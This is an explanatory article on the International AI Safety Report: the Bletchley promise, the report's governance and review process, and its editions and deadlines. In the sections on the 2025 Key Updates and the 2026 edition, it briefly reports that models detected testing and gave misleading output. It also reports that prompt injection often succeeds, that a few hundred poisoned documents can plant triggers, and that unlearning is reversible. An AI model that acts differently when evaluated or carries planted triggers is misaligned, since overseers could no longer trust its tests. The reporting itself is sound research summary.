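# The International AI Safety Report: how the scientific report promised at Bletchley Park was delivered

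## What was promised at Bletchley Park

The International AI Safety Report is a series of reviews of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they carry, and how well people can test for or reduce those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, and two shorter updates came out in late 2025. The series originated on 2 November 2023, when governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the most capable AI systems. Forecasters often have to judge how much such promises are worth, so it matters exactly what these governments promised and which of them promised to do anything.

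### The summit and its successors

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* gave the speed of AI development as the reason, and cited dozens of experts who had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. The government also wanted to raise Britain's standing. The press release described the British AI sector as behind only those of the US and China, and said that being outside the EU helped the country act quickly. Ada Derana's *UK to host world's first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributed the announcement to an "often uphill battle to show the UK's post-Brexit relevance". As the delegates arrived, LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit* recalled that Sunak had hoped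 to make the country the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

By the autumn the government had narrowed the summit's subject to frontier AI. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The two dangers it focused on were misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation mostly to other forums. The first of the summit's five objectives was a shared understanding of the risks. Six days before the event, Sunak argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that without one "we cannot hope to work together to address them".

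The organisers deliberately kept the guest list short, planning for around 100 participants. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees from 31 October, includes 27 governments besides the host, among them the United States and China, as well as AI developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, universities, campaign groups and bodies such as the United Nations. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the final number of participants as about 150.

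The Bletchley summit was the first in a series. Seoul hosted the second in May 2024 and Paris the third in February 2025. The fourth took place in New Delhi on 16–20 February 2026, according to Rediff's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). Geneva will host the fifth on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the sixth in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

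### Promises without legal force

None of the texts from Bletchley has the form of a treaty. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works to clarify international law, is drafting guidance on documents of this type. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) gives the definition adopted by the commission's drafting committee. Such an agreement is made in writing by states or international organisations and "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. It may well contain commitments, but these are political, and a government that drops one breaks no law. The Bletchley Declaration, the main text of the summit, fits this description. The governments "affirm", "welcome" and "resolve" in it, but they do not take on any duty. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* dismissed it as "well-intentioned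 but apparently non-binding".

When a government's pledge is not legally binding, much depends on what kind of pledge it is. A deliverable pledge is a promise to produce something definite, such as a report or an institute, while a behavioural pledge is a promise to act differently or accept a limit. Governments made both kinds at Bletchley. They agreed to support the report, and on the same day ten countries and the EU set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) what they "plan, depending on their circumstances," to do about testing new AI models.

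An outsider can check a deliverable pledge by finding the document and its date, and a single willing government can often keep the pledge for everyone. To check a behavioural pledge, an outsider has to follow what many governments or companies do over a long period, much of it out of sight, and then judge whether they would have done it anyway. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a government can deliver a report so thin that it only technically keeps the promise, and a promise to keep producing reports is partly a promise about conduct.

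### The Declaration and the Chair's statement

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, sets out a two-item agenda that the signatories agreed to on 1 November. The first item is to identify risks of shared concern, build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of these risks", and sustain that understanding as capabilities increase. The second concerns national policies. The governments also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The Declaration does not mention a report or specify an author, product or deadline for any of these commitments, and almost any research programme or conference would satisfy them.

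The promise is in a separate six-paragraph text from the day after the Bletchley Declaration, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). It is a statement by the Chair, which here means the United Kingdom as host of the summit (Bengio chairs the report). The British government linked the statement to the Declaration by presenting the report as "part of the commitment in the Bletchley Declaration".

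A chair's statement is weaker than a declaration that ministers sign, because in it the host describes what the others have agreed to. China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, signed the Declaration on the Wednesday, but according to Rappler China was not present on the Thursday and did not put its name to the agreement on testing. The Thursday statement on the report still lists China, because it covers all the countries "represented at Bletchley Park". A forecaster should probably treat a country's listing as a sign of goodwill, and look for further evidence before counting on its government for anything.

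### The clauses

The UK government opened the statement by promising an "international, independent and inclusive" report but did not define these words. Independence is the hardest to define, because one government had picked the chair and would also assemble the staff, and the statement contains no rule on who has the final decision on the text. For inclusiveness, the statement provides an Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the countries at the summit and from "other partner countries", so a country that had not attended could still take part. The panel's task was to advise, and the statement gives it no vote or veto.

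Bengio was to write the report with "a diverse group of leading AI academics", and the government specified only that their number be "appropriate". They were to summarise the best existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI and identify priorities for further research, but produce no new material. This required no laboratory or privileged access to a company's models. The government expected the report to inform policy at home and abroad, but it would make no policy or regulatory recommendations, so countries that wanted strict rules for AI and countries that wanted none could both support it. The government also meant the report to complement work at the UN, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental research forum, and to inform the UN's advisory body on AI.

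The report was due "ahead of the next AI Safety Summit", which could have meant either of two meetings. According to the UK government's closing press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and France would host the next in-person summit in a year's time. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) gave the months as April and November 2024. Bengio therefore had half a year on the strict reading and a year on the looser one. The organisers later called the meetings the AI Seoul Summit and the AI Action Summit, so the names do not settle which one was meant. Anyone who wrote resolution criteria (rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the promise had been kept) in November 2023 would have had to choose a reading and state it.

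According to the statement, the report was intended to create a shared understanding of the risks "and to sustain that understanding as capabilities continue to increase". One report cannot do that for long in a field that moves this fast, so the phrase suggests further editions. Sunak also spoke that day of an "inaugural report" (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023), which again suggests successors. But the government named no second edition, no interval between editions and no source of money for them, and *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) puts the initial mandate at one year. The governments firmly promised only one report, and had stated no more than an intention to continue the work after it.

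### Who undertook what

The statement gives the UK a much larger role than the other countries. The UK "has commissioned" Bengio and "will stand up the Secretariat", the staff who support the Chair and the panel, while the other countries "have agreed to support the development" of the report. In its summary of the whole summit, the UK government described their part in milder terms, writing that all the countries present "welcomed the UK's initiative". It also wrote that its own Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had commissioned Bengio. Ministers used the same language a week later in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Bengio also described himself as "appointed by the UK Government" in a comment for *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, a notice from Mila, the AI institute he founded.

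Sunak claimed more for the other governments, saying in his closing speech that every country "has committed to nominate experts", with the support of the UN Secretary-General. That fits the plan for an advisory panel, and nominating experts seems to be the only concrete task that any government other than Britain's accepted. In the statement, no other government pledged money or staff, or promised to endorse the findings or act on them.

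How many countries gave that backing depends on the document. The Declaration has 28 countries and the EU on its list, and the Chair's statement has 29 and the EU. The extra name is Mexico, which also appears in the UK government's PDF of the statement (2023), so a later slip on the web page cannot be the cause. The government explained the difference in neither text. Two other countries also moved between the lists:

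| Country | Confirmed attendees, 31 October | Declaration, 1 November | Statement on the report, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | no | yes | yes |
| Mexico | no | no | yes |
| New Zealand | yes | no (joined on 23 October 2024) | no |

This small discrepancy has already caused some confusion. Pouget and colleagues, for example, credit 28 countries and the EU with launching the report, but those are the signatories of the Declaration.

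### From an "IPCC for AI" to a commissioned review

In the two weeks before the summit, others had proposed something larger. On 19 October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called in the Financial Times for an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) proposed that computer scientists and researchers run it, without diplomats or political appointees, and that it avoid both original research and policy proposals. On 27 October, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) described a fuller version, which would be a permanent organisation with stable funding that regularly evaluated the state of AI and developed internationally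 recognised benchmarks. Its signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

Sunak took up the comparison on 26 October, saying that the world should "take inspiration" from the IPCC. He said he would propose "a truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, "to publish a State of AI Science report". Stickings (2023), in *Rishi Sunak seeks 'peace of mind' about AI dangers*, took this to mean that the summit would vote on an AI equivalent of the climate panel, and the Institute for Government, a London think tank, read the plan similarly. On 30 October Sunak still wrote in the Irish Times that the panel would publish the report.

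Three days later Sunak told the summit that "the whole international community has agreed" to his proposal, but the statement his government issued that day differed from it. The panel would now advise on the report instead of writing it. One scientist and a group of academics would write it, and the statement gives other governments no part in choosing those academics. Organisations would no longer nominate anyone, and there would be no standing body. Scientific consensus, which Sunak had described as the purpose of the IPCC, was replaced by the weaker aim of a "shared science-based understanding". The statement does not mention the IPCC, though Sunak still cited it in his speech. Some later accounts still reflect the earlier proposal. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, credits Bletchley with "the establishment of a panel to produce" the report,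 which is closer to what Sunak proposed than to the statement.

Much of what was dropped would have been slow. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and Pouget and colleagues estimate that the whole process usually takes five to seven years. A panel working that way could not have met a deadline of six or even twelve months. The Chair's statement is fairly close to what Suleyman and Schmidt had asked for on who should write and on keeping out of research and policy, and differs mainly on permanence. UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026) reported that a scientific panel on AI, later created within the United Nations, published its first assessment in July 2026.

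## How the report is produced

The statement issued at Bletchley left open who would have the final say over the report's text. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: principles and procedures* (2024), published three months later on 1 February, gives the Chair that authority. Governments can comment on drafts through their nominees, and a nominee who still objects can ask for the objection to appear in the report, but no government can delete or rewrite a sentence.

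Most of the principles are standard for a scientific review. Contributors must be open about their interests, and the text must show where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. A less usual principle allows the writers to cite work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves so quickly. Such work must be "high-quality", a term the rules do not define.

### The Chair and his appointment

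Bengio has the final say on the report's scope, the writing group's membership and the content, "including wording in the final version". He also picks the senior advisers and chairs the Expert Advisory Panel's meetings.

British ministers gave him these powers. *International Resource* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's notice about a contract for the second full edition, describes him as a "direct Ministerial Appointment" and records that the Secretary of State had agreed to keep him on for another 12 months. The rules give other governments no part in choosing or replacing a chair. The Crown owns the copyright in the reports, though anyone may reuse them under an open licence.

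In the foreword to the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), Bengio stresses that the UK government had agreed to give the writers "complete independence". No government could edit the text, so the independence was real, but it depended on one government choosing a suitable person and then leaving him alone. After the first full edition, the UK government went further and wrote that there had been "no industry or government influence over the content". That is hard to reconcile with the process, in which officials from several ministries commented on the drafts and the rules excluded only government control of the text.

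### Writers and senior advisers

The secretariat recruits the writers and advises on the mix of people, which Bengio decides. The writing group drafts the chapters. The senior advisers provide "direction, advice, and support". They have included both Stuart Russell, who has long warned about loss of control over AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of many such warnings. No employee of a major AI company is listed as a writer of any edition. The contributor page notes when an adviser later took a job that might raise doubts. Pascale Fung, for example, advised on the interim report before joining Meta.

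For the second full edition, the British government funded the writers through Mila, which was to recruit and employ them, along with designers, proofreaders and a copyeditor. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave Mila the contract without a competition, partly on the ground that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio and only Mila could ensure this. The arrangement separates the writers somewhat from the British civil service, but it also makes the process more dependent on Bengio.

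The contributor pages of the three editions show how the operation has grown. The figures below are counts of the names on those pages, with the scientific lead and the lead writers counted as writers. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is the first full edition, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the second.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second full edition, February 2026 |
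|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Seats on the panel | 32 | 33 | 32 |
| Companies reviewing drafts | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Civil society and research bodies reviewing drafts | 4 | 19 | 30 |
| Secretariat staff named, UK | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Secretariat staff named, Mila | 1 | 2 | 5 |

### The governments' nominees

Thirty countries, the EU and the UN each nominated one member of the first panel. The thirtieth country was New Zealand, which the Bletchley statement on the report does not list. The OECD received a seat for the first full edition.

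The rules set no qualifications for nominees, and governments have chosen different kinds of people. The UK government's panel list of July 2025, *International AI Safety Report*, shows that Brazil and Chile nominated academics, France its national coordinator for AI, the United States a Commerce Department lawyer, and Japan Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. Some nominees can speak for a ministry and others only for themselves, so a comment from the panel does not always reflect a government's view.

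The panel should meet at least twice during the work on each report, and after publication its members should promote the findings in their own countries. The rules contain no quorum and no vote, so a vacant seat does not delay the work. In July 2025, seven months before the second full edition was published, Australia and the Philippines had not yet nominated anyone. Australia eventually nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The United States had left the panel by then, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts 29 nominating countries.

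No country from outside the summit has accepted the offer of a place, and every country on the 2026 list was invited to Bletchley. Bengio said in *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK government press release that presented the panel, that the countries behind the Declaration "will all have a hand in its writing". This promised more than the rules published the same day allowed, because the countries' nominees could only advise the person who decided the report's content.

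### Who reads the drafts, and when

For the interim report, the panel helped settle the scope and later commented on the full draft. The secretariat collected the comments and coordinated the edits. The panel then received a near-final version, which was its last chance to object.

In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio explained that he had excluded "private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest" from this first round and had taken advice from only a very limited set of civil society groups. The four outside research and policy bodies that the secretariat thanked for their comments were all based in Britain. Despite the exclusion, Kitano of Sony could comment because he was on the panel as Japan's nominee. Bengio also recognised the drawback of excluding companies, which do much of the research on AI risks and drive most of the advances in capabilities, so he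 invited both them and civil society to submit evidence for the next edition.

Fourteen companies reviewed the first full edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI joined them for the second, while Zhipu is no longer listed. Bengio and colleagues describe a two-stage review for that edition, in which outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, the companies and the civil society groups commented on a consolidated draft. The writers adopted suggestions "where appropriate". About 70 more people read parts of it informally.

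AI developers are therefore now commenting on an assessment of their own products' dangers. This is defensible because they know things that nobody else does and the writers are free to ignore their comments. But the contributor pages give only the reviewers' names, so readers cannot tell what changes OpenAI or Meta asked for or whether the writers made them. The civil society review is also less independent than the number of organisations suggests, because at least five of the 30 bodies that reviewed the 2026 edition, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had a staff member among the writers.

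### What happens when the panel disagrees

Under the rules, the Chair and the secretariat first try to resolve disputes over the content by bringing the panel to a consensus. If panel meetings do not produce one, the Chair decides. The secretariat then circulates the near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may have that view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. Only panel members have this right, not writers or senior advisers.

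Only Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee, used the procedure for the interim report. He wrote both entries on the page headed "Differing views". In the first he objected to the report's "excessively negative" tone. He accepted that the report described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could give readers the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He thought policymakers would then take less notice of the report.

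In his second entry, he asked that later editions assess what generative AI does to the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and describe both regulatory and technical approaches that could reduce such harms. He also asked for a discussion of human rights assessments carried out before AI systems are developed and deployed, and called their absence a significant omission.

The dissent was mild. Seoighe did not dispute any scientific finding, and neither entry delayed publication. The Chair kept his text, and the objection took up part of one page at the back. A government with a veto could have used the same complaint about tone to demand changes on every page.

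The dissent's later effect is harder to establish. The "About this report" page in the first full edition has a new passage on the benefits of AI, which states that "in most applications, AI helps individuals and organisations be more effective". This may have been a response to Seoighe, though other readers could easily have made the same point. The series moved away from the dissent on human rights, which the 2026 edition leaves largely to other assessments, along with fairness and privacy.

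Neither full edition lists a "Differing views" page in its table of contents. This does not prove the panel was unanimous, because the rules also allow dissent in footnotes, and a member who disagreed may not have thought it worth the trouble to record it. The contributors to the first full edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The procedure was apparently still available in July 2025, when *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the UK government's web notice accompanying the rules, still said that the report could note dissenting views.

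### Staff and money

The secretariat is responsible for delivering the report on time and to a high standard. It recruits the writers, convenes the panel and advises the Chair on how to make the text suitable for policymakers. Most of its named staff work at the UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and the rest are at Mila. Only three of the eight British staff named in January 2025 were still listed a year later, along with both people from Mila.

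The British government does not appear to have published a total budget, but several contracts are public. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) records a £200,000 contract with Mila for the interim report and the first full edition. The parties entered into it in August 2024, three months after the interim report came out. The sum rose to £720,000 for the second edition, according to the department's award notice, *International Resource* (2025). A separate contract for translating that edition was worth £62,820 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025).

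These contracts add up to about £983,000. The two-day summit at Bletchley cost the same department £27.7 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The contracts leave out the salaries of the British secretariat and the time of the nominees, so the full cost of the report must be higher, but it is still cheap by government standards.

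### What changed for the 2026 edition

The February 2024 rules applied only to the interim report and the first full edition, and they called for a review and update before any further report. It is not clear whether this happened. The change log of the government's web notice, which runs to July 2025, records a new list of panel members but no new rules. The best guide to the procedure for the second full edition is the description in the edition itself.

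The biggest change that Bengio and colleagues describe is the second edition's narrower scope. It covers "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops the first edition's treatment of bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. Bengio made the change after consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The second edition also presents more specific scenarios and forecasts, drawing on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

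One lead writer and one scientific lead ran the writing team for the earlier editions. For the second full edition, Bengio appointed two lead writers, three chapter leads and four core writers. The former leads, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, helped plan it until July 2025 and then stayed on as consultants.

According to the contributor page, the panel gave "technical feedback only", and neither the report nor the panel endorses any policy or regulatory approach. The panel never had any power over the text, so this wording takes none away. The wording does make it easier for a government to join if it wants to hear about the risks of AI without seeming to favour regulation.

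### The comparison with the climate panel

The British government has said more than once that the IPCC inspired the report. Unlike the report, however, the IPCC's summaries need line-by-line approval from governments. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) argue in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that this secures the political support of the governments involved, and they note that the IPCC's assessments became the scientific foundation for the Paris Agreement. A government that has accepted every line of a summary will find it awkward to dispute the science afterwards.

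Such approval takes time, and it can affect the content. Velasco and colleagues warn that governments may shape what a summary emphasises or softens. According to Pouget and colleagues, critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions about climate impacts too optimistic for the sake of compromise. An assessment of AI would be at least as exposed to this, since much of it concerns future risks on which there is little evidence.

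An IPCC assessment cycle usually lasts five to seven years. On that schedule, the report commissioned at Bletchley would have appeared between late 2028 and late 2030. The IPCC's first assessment is a fairer comparison. It took about two years, from 1988 to 1990, which is four times as long as Bengio took to produce the interim report.

The Chair's authority proved useful with the first full edition. The writers finished it on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in late January, OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model, which did far better than its predecessors on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note under his own name, explaining the results and telling readers to bear them in mind when reading the risk assessments. If 30 governments had already agreed on a summary, someone would have had to reopen the negotiation or publish an outdated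 text.

The drawback of this process is that the result binds hardly anyone. The disclaimer in the first two editions states that the report "does not represent the views" of the Chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. The 2026 edition changed this to "does not necessarily represent". A minister can welcome the report and later disregard it without being inconsistent.

Some designs fall between the two. The UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, founded in 1955, has scientists from 31 member states. According to Pouget and colleagues, governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve them, and the UN General Assembly lends the reports authority by acknowledging them in resolutions. This is the existing model closest to Bengio's report, which has no parent body like the General Assembly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent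 Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a different compromise for the UN's panel on AI. Under this proposal, an advisory council could amend the wording of a report by a two-thirds majority, and would approve the final text by consensus if possible and by two-thirds if not. No single state would have a veto, but a large enough group could still remove a finding it disliked.

### One report or two

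Pouget and colleagues concluded in August 2024 that no single organisation could do the whole job. Their paper came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative had held the month before. It was not purely an outsiders' critique, since one of its 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng, was also in Bengio's writing group. They praised the interim report as the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks, and then listed four limits of the process behind it:

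- It covered only general-purpose AI, and so left out systems such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms that already affect many people.
- It dealt with risks, although many countries care as much or more about the benefits. Here they cited Seoighe's dissent.
- It involved only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, under procedures that the UK had set alone.
- It relied on published sources and had no means of taking in classified or proprietary data, or the views of the public.

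Their main argument was that fixing some of these faults makes others worse. Including more countries would give the findings more political weight but slow the work down. Wider coverage would attract governments mainly interested in economic growth, but countries worried about the risks might feel that it diluted the subject. Relying strictly on peer-reviewed research would protect the report's rigour but exclude the most current information, much of which belongs to companies.

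They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would run a slow, broad process in which governments helped to write the text, as in the IPCC. Meanwhile, independent scientists would produce a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year, with a permanent home and long-term funding. None of the possible hosts was ideal. The OECD had the most experience with such reports but would struggle to include China as an equal. The network of national AI safety institutes had technical knowledge but too few members. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, had wide membership but uncertain funding. They also conceded that if there could be only one process, it should probably be a scientific report led by the UN.

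The argument that one process cannot do everything seems sound, but political approval may matter less than the paper suggests. A counterexample in the paper is the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change. The British government commissioned it and no other government approved it, but the UN still used it in its own work because it was good.

What has happened since partly matches the recommendation. In 2025 the UN set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to report every year on AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and Bengio's 2026 edition deliberately has a narrower scope to divide the work between them. But the UN panel is not quite what Pouget and colleagues recommended. It consists of individual experts, including, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. That looks closer to a scientist-led body,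 which they had advised the UN against, than to an IPCC for AI. If so, governments don't negotiate the text of either report, and both still lack the political ownership that the IPCC has.

Reviews by companies have eased access to industry knowledge, but a company that comments on a draft does not have to share its data. The report also lacks a permanent home. In *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, published in January 2025, the UK government promised to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". When the second full edition came out a year later, the secretariat was still based in London and Montreal.

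## What was published, and whether it was on time

Bengio and his writers have produced five documents since Bletchley. Three are long reports, and each came out less than two weeks before a summit. The other two are Key Updates, short reports on what has changed between full editions.

### The interim report, May 2024

The UK government published the interim report on 17 May 2024, the week before the Seoul summit and about six and a half months after the promise. Bengio counts 75 contributing experts, including the governments' nominees. The report covered only general-purpose AI, discussing in turn what it could do, what could go wrong and which technical methods might help. It grouped the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses, and both full editions have kept these categories.

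The contributors agreed that capabilities had grown quickly. Five years earlier the best language models could rarely produce a coherent paragraph, and by 2024 some could hold long conversations and write short computer programs. But they disagreed about what would come next. Some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. The contributors also found that every method for assessing or reducing the risks had limits, and that techniques for explaining why a model produces a given output were especially weak.

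Bengio presented the document as unfinished. In the foreword he promised to add evidence and scientific viewpoints "as we work toward the final version".

### The first full report, January 2025

That version followed on 29 January 2025, 12 days before the Paris summit opened. Bengio counts 96 experts this time, which the British government rounded up to 100. The text is much longer, with the conclusion on page 214 instead of page 83, mostly because it goes into more detail. Both versions cover the same 13 risks, from fake content and cyber attacks to copyright, with small changes to the titles. The main additions are a discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and more attention to gaps in the evidence and the problems they cause policymakers.

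The contributors reported that new models had become much better at tests of programming and scientific reasoning since May. They also noted that many companies were now investing in AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little or no human supervision. In its press release, the UK government identified the main open questions as how fast capabilities will advance, how the models work internally, and how developers can make them behave reliably.

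The UK government did not add summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish until 18 February, a week after the Paris summit ended, according to the change log on its official web page for this edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

### The Key Updates, October and November 2025

The first Key Update came out on 15 October 2025, between summits. Bengio explained the new format in the foreword, writing that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The update covered capabilities and their implications for a few of the risks.

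Its main finding was that many of the past year's biggest gains had come from rewarding models for solving problems correctly, and from giving them more computing power to reason step by step before answering. Previously, developers had improved their models largely by making them bigger. Several models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in over 100 fields, compared with less than 5% for models from early 2024. Success rates on realistic workplace tasks were still low, and the overall effect on jobs and wages was small. The paper also described a few laboratory studies in which models had detected that researchers were testing them and had produced misleading output.

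The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 25 November 2025, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). The update turned from risks to safeguards, and found that developers were increasingly combining several imperfect safeguards so that one might stop what another had missed. Defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker writes inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, had improved somewhat, but an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts. Researchers had also tried to make open-weight models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others had reversed this by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples.

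This update did not cover society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Bengio and colleagues said the 2026 edition would, and it has a chapter on the subject.

### The second full report, February 2026

PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) dates the second full edition to 3 February 2026, 13 days before the New Delhi summit opened. More than 100 experts contributed. It is the only edition shorter than the one before it, and its conclusion is on page 146.

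The cut came from the narrower focus on emerging risks. The number of risks with their own chapter fell from 13 to eight. Bengio and colleagues dropped the chapters on bias, the environment, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research, and added one on human autonomy. Most of the change was in the systemic risks, which went from six chapters to two.

The findings were more worrying than those of a year earlier. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing before release had become less reliable because models now more often distinguished tests from real use. In October the evidence for this had been a small number of laboratory studies. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, though across much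 of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than 10% of the population used them.

The report's forecast of future progress was almost as uncertain as in 2024. It said that progress until 2030 might slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, and added only that current trends were consistent with continued improvement.

### The score

The Chair's statement at Bletchley set one deadline, the next summit. In the rules of 1 February 2024, the UK government scheduled a first publication for the second quarter of that year and a second for the fourth. It also stated an "ambition" to announce, before the second publication, the plan for later reports. The table shows whether these deadlines were met.

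| Clause | Due date | Delivery | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the report ahead of the next summit | Seoul, May 2024, or Paris, 10 February 2025 | Interim report on 17 May 2024, full report on 29 January 2025 | Kept, unless Seoul was the deadline and an interim report does not count |
| First publication in the second quarter of 2024 | 30 June 2024 | 17 May 2024 | Kept |
| Second publication in the fourth quarter of 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | Missed by 29 days |
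| Announce the plan for later reports before the second publication | Before 29 January 2025 | Short notice on 29 January 2025 | Narrowly missed |
| Take advice from a panel of countries' representatives | Each report | Panel in place for all five publications | Kept |
| Keep to a narrow scope, the capabilities and risks of frontier AI | Each report | Broad until January 2025, narrower in 2026 | Kept loosely at first, closely in 2026 |
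| Summarise existing research and produce no new material | Each report | Reviews of published work, with outside forecasts in 2026 | Kept |
| Identify priorities for research | Each report | Open questions and evidence gaps | Kept |
| Make no policy or regulatory recommendations | Each report | None made | Kept |
| Sustain the shared understanding as capabilities increase | None | Five publications in under 21 months, apparently none in the ten months since | Kept until February 2026, doubtful since |

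The International AI Safety Report at first covered more than the governments had asked for. The Chair's statement specified a "narrowly defined scope", but the report also covered copyright and the environment, which are hard to see as questions about frontier AI in particular. Few people would call this extra coverage a broken promise. The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor and closer to the original mandate, and it cites the Bletchley Declaration's emphasis on the frontier to explain the new focus.

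The ban on new material also needs some interpretation, because the forecasts in the 2026 edition rest partly on new research. Other organisations did that research and the writers reported it, as a review is meant to do, though someone applying the clause very literally might still object.

The International AI Safety Report came closest to giving policy advice when it described the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report did not recommend either course.

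They were freer to recommend research, since the clause on priorities called for it. Other researchers have made some use of these recommendations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint agenda from a conference of academics, AI developers and officials, takes its proposals from Bengio's report and several similar frameworks. This is weak evidence of outside demand, because Bengio sits on the steering committee.

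### Does an interim report count?

Only the interim report was ready for the Seoul summit, the next one after Bletchley. On the strict reading, the deadline was therefore met only if that document was "the Report".

The British government's descriptions support both answers. The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*, from May 2024, announced that the UK "has published the first International Scientific Report". The UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, a press release from the same month, called it the "first iteration" and said that a final report would follow. By January 2025 the government was calling the full edition the "first". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) told the MP Chi Onwurah in a letter that the full edition "delivers on the mandate" of the nations at Bletchley, which could suggest that the interim report had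 not.

The interim report should count as the promised report. The Chair's statement describes a review of existing research on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, chaired by Bengio and advised by a panel of government representatives, and the document of May 2024 fits that description. The statement does not use the words "final" or "complete". The interim report was also substantial, addressing all 13 of the risks that the full edition later covered. The government had said in February that the first report would come in "two iterations", so it did not invent the interim label at the last minute to excuse a late report.

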